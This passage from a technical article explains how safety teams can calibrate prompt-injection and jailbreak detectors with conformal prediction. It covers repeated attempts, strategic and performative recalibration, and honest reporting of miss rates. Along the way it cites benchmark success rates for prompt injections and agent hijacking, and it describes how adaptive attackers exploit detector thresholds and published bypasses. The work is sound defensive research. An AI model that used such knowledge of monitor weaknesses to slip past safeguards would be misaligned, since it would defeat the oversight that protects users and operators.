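The team cannot tell these cases apart using a calibration set with one attempt per request. It would need to collect repeated attempts at the same request to find out which case is closest. The table also assumes that the attacker wants one particular answer. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can switch to a new request each time, which brings the chance of at least one miss in ten tries back to 65%.

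Published measurements fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which the security firm Gray Swan tested that model against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The simple formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives 38% for ten, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. The benchmark tested a model's own resistance, not a detector with a conformal threshold, so the success rate against a detector could rise differently with more attempts.

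*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes similar tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Repeating each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and CAISI reports successful attacks against every model.

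An operator can limit the number of tries, for example by suspending an account after three flagged prompts. If the detector misses each harmful prompt independently with probability 10%, an attacker with one account has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of getting a prompt through before being suspended. But people can open new accounts, so the operator has to count attempts per attacker, which is harder than counting them per account.

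### Calibrating on the expected response

Adaptive testing has defeated many published defences, including all 12 that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined. A team could instead try to predict how attackers will adapt and allow for it during calibration. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) give a method for this in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*.

The team defines a family of responses, each of which turns an original prompt into one that someone might send after learning how the detector scores prompts. It then calibrates on the lowest score that each of its 40 harmful prompts can reach, as it would for bounded changes. Unlike the earlier threat models, which included every edit within a fixed limit, the family describes what people are likely to do.

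Csillag and colleagues suggest two main ways to build the family. The team can assume that people weigh benefits against costs, so that someone with prompt x sends the version x′ that maximises

u(x′) − c(x, x′)/λ.

Here u is the benefit of sending x′, for instance a lower detector score, and c is the effort of turning x into x′. Varying λ from 0 to 1 ranges from leaving the prompt unchanged to the full response. Alternatively, the team can run a simulator, such as a language model playing the part of a user, that alters the prompt step by step, up to a maximum number of steps.

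The guarantee covers all the modelled responses at once. On average, at most 4/41 of harmful requests have any modelled version that gets through, so someone who tries ten modelled versions of one request still has at most a 9.8% chance of success. Ordinary calibration can't limit eventual success in this way, but the limit applies only within the family and only to one request. If the responses are random, it covers one draw of each response, not repeated draws.

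In a test on Spambase, simulated spammers altered their emails' features to make a classifier less likely to label them as spam. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 15% coverage and the strategic method had 91%. However, the strategic method's prediction sets held 1.06 more labels on average, out of a possible two, so it probably returned both "spam" and "not spam" for many emails. For a classifier trained to anticipate the spammers' responses, ordinary calibration gave 40% coverage, while the strategic method gave 90% with only 0.38 extra labels.

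These results depend on the simulated spammers behaving as assumed during calibration. In another experiment, the guarantee held when people made less effort than the model allowed for, but generally failed when they made more, unless the model already allowed for so much effort that more made little difference.

Csillag and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong model by the average total variation distance between the real response and the closest modelled one. When responses are fixed, a small error can make this bound uninformative. For example, if the model predicts one exact wording and the attacker always changes one more word, the distance is 1. They therefore recommend adding randomness to the modelled responses. Even then, a team can only simulate tactics that it can think of or that its simulator can generate.

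### When the threshold changes the attacks

A team that can't predict how attackers will respond to a threshold could deploy it, collect the attacks people send in response, and recalibrate. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the data it is supposed to predict.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from the safest threshold, which for a detector means flagging everything. In each round, the team collects labelled data under the threshold in use and then relaxes the threshold a little. The new threshold must satisfy

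observed error + margin for sampling error + τ × change in threshold ≤ target.

The last term accounts for how people react to the change. If τ is larger than the true strength of that reaction, then with high confidence the error rate stays within the target in every round. Nobody knows the true strength, so Li and colleagues recommend choosing τ based on knowledge of the problem. They tested the method on predicting loan defaults.

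The method needs far more data than the running example provides. The margin for sampling error has to be less than half the target to ensure that the method makes progress and ends reasonably close to the target. For a 10% target miss rate at 95% confidence, the simple formula from the section on sample size requires about 600 harmful prompts in every round. The team would also have to find the harmful prompts that got through, most of which are unlabeled.

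Repeated recalibration may not reach a stable threshold. Suppose the team lowers its threshold by 0.10, and attackers respond by lowering their prompts' scores by half as much. The team then lowers the threshold by another 0.05, attackers respond with 0.025, and so on. The threshold's total drop approaches 0.20. If attackers respond with nine-tenths of each change, the total approaches 1.00. If they match each change in full, the threshold keeps falling until the system flags everything.

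Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, turned this kind of feedback into a theorem. They look for coverage at an equilibrium, where retraining on the data that a predictor brings about gives the same predictor again. Their measure of feedback is the sensitivity L, which satisfies

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × d(f, g).

Here D(f) is the distribution of data after deploying predictor f, TV is the total variation distance, and d measures how different two predictors are. For a detector, L would be large if many attackers had prompts that scored just above the threshold and could easily get them below it.

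When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee that it will both reach the target coverage and sometimes rule out a label in every environment with that sensitivity, however much data it has. A detector that never rules out a label treats every prompt as possibly harmful.

The proof uses a forecaster who predicts how often a yes-or-no outcome will be yes. In one environment, the true frequency is always slightly above the forecast, so repeated corrections push the forecast up almost to 1. In the other, it is always slightly below, so the forecast falls almost to 0. At equilibrium, the only useful answer is "yes" in one environment and "no" in the other. But for any sample size, the two environments can be so similar at each step that the forecaster can't tell from the data which one they are in.

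When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs more data. A small difference δ between two environments grows to δ/(1 − L) at equilibrium, so the team has to estimate everything more precisely. Halving an estimation error takes about four times as much data, and the required sample therefore grows in proportion to

1/(1 − L)².

This is 4 times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9, so 40 harmful prompts would become 160 or 4,000. Those figures are rough, because the theorem describes growth rates and ignores constants. In one simulation, the fitted curve gave about 204 samples with no feedback and 525 at L = 0.5, or 2.6 times as many. Without certain smoothness conditions, the proven data requirement is higher and grows as 1/(1 − L)³.

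A safety team would find it hard to use L = 1 as a warning line, because the value of L depends on the units in which the team measures changes to its detector. If it rescales the scores from 0–100 to 0–1 and measures changes in the threshold, L becomes 100 times as large. A more practical test is whether each round of recalibration leads to a smaller change than the last. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise estimating the feedback from pilot deployments and, if it is too strong, weakening it before collecting more data. An operator might weaken it by hiding scores from users.

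### Attackers may never reach an equilibrium

The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists and that the data depend only on which predictor is in use. Under the second assumption, an operator who deployed the same detector in January and June would face the same distribution of attacks both times. This is plausible for loan applicants who respond to a bank's published rules. It is less plausible for attackers, who remember what they learned in January and by June may have shared a bypass or adopted a method that didn't exist before.

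New methods also arrive suddenly. L limits how far the data can move when the predictor changes slightly, but one published jailbreak can move most harmful traffic below the threshold overnight. Even at equilibrium, the guarantee is an average over the whole population, so a few people could still succeed every time. It also doesn't cover the period before equilibrium, when attackers are still learning and the operator is still collecting data.

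A period with few reported bypasses is weak evidence that attackers and the detector have reached an equilibrium. Attackers may have given up, or they may have found a way past the detector that nobody has reported.

### How to word the claim

A useful miss rate comes with an account of who wrote the attacks, when, what they knew about the detector, and how the team decided what was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test set and found that answering would clearly break the relevant policy for only one. The method of judging whether an attack succeeded matters as much. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times, a check for refusal phrases counted every request as a success at least once, while a language model that read the answers did so for half of them.

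Anyone reporting a miss rate should give the number of calibration prompts and the number of independent attackers or templates that produced them. They should also say whether the rate is an average or a high-confidence limit, because the two can differ widely for the same threshold.

A miss rate should be reported with the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting cumulative failures over repeated attempts, because which attack looks stronger can depend on how many are allowed. In their tests, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after they changed the number of responses and searches allowed. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as described by VentureBeat, is more informative than a single rate because it gives results for different numbers of attempts. In one setting, a prompt injection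 failed in all 200 attempts. In another, without safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

Finally, the claim should include how far attackers could adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. CAISI found a larger increase in attack success, from 11% to 81%, when testers developed new attacks for the model they were testing.

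For the running example, the operator could write:

"We calibrated the detector on 40 harmful prompts from 40 attackers, whom we chose at random from our red-team pool in October 2026. None of the attackers had seen the detector. For a single attempt by an attacker from the same pool, the expected miss rate is at most 9.8%. We are 95% confident that the miss rate of the threshold now in use is at most 18.3%. We have no limit for repeated attempts, or for people who have learned how the detector responds."

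If someone later publishes a prompt that gets past the detector, the stated miss rate still holds for the original pool of prompts, but the operator should stop using it to describe current attacks.
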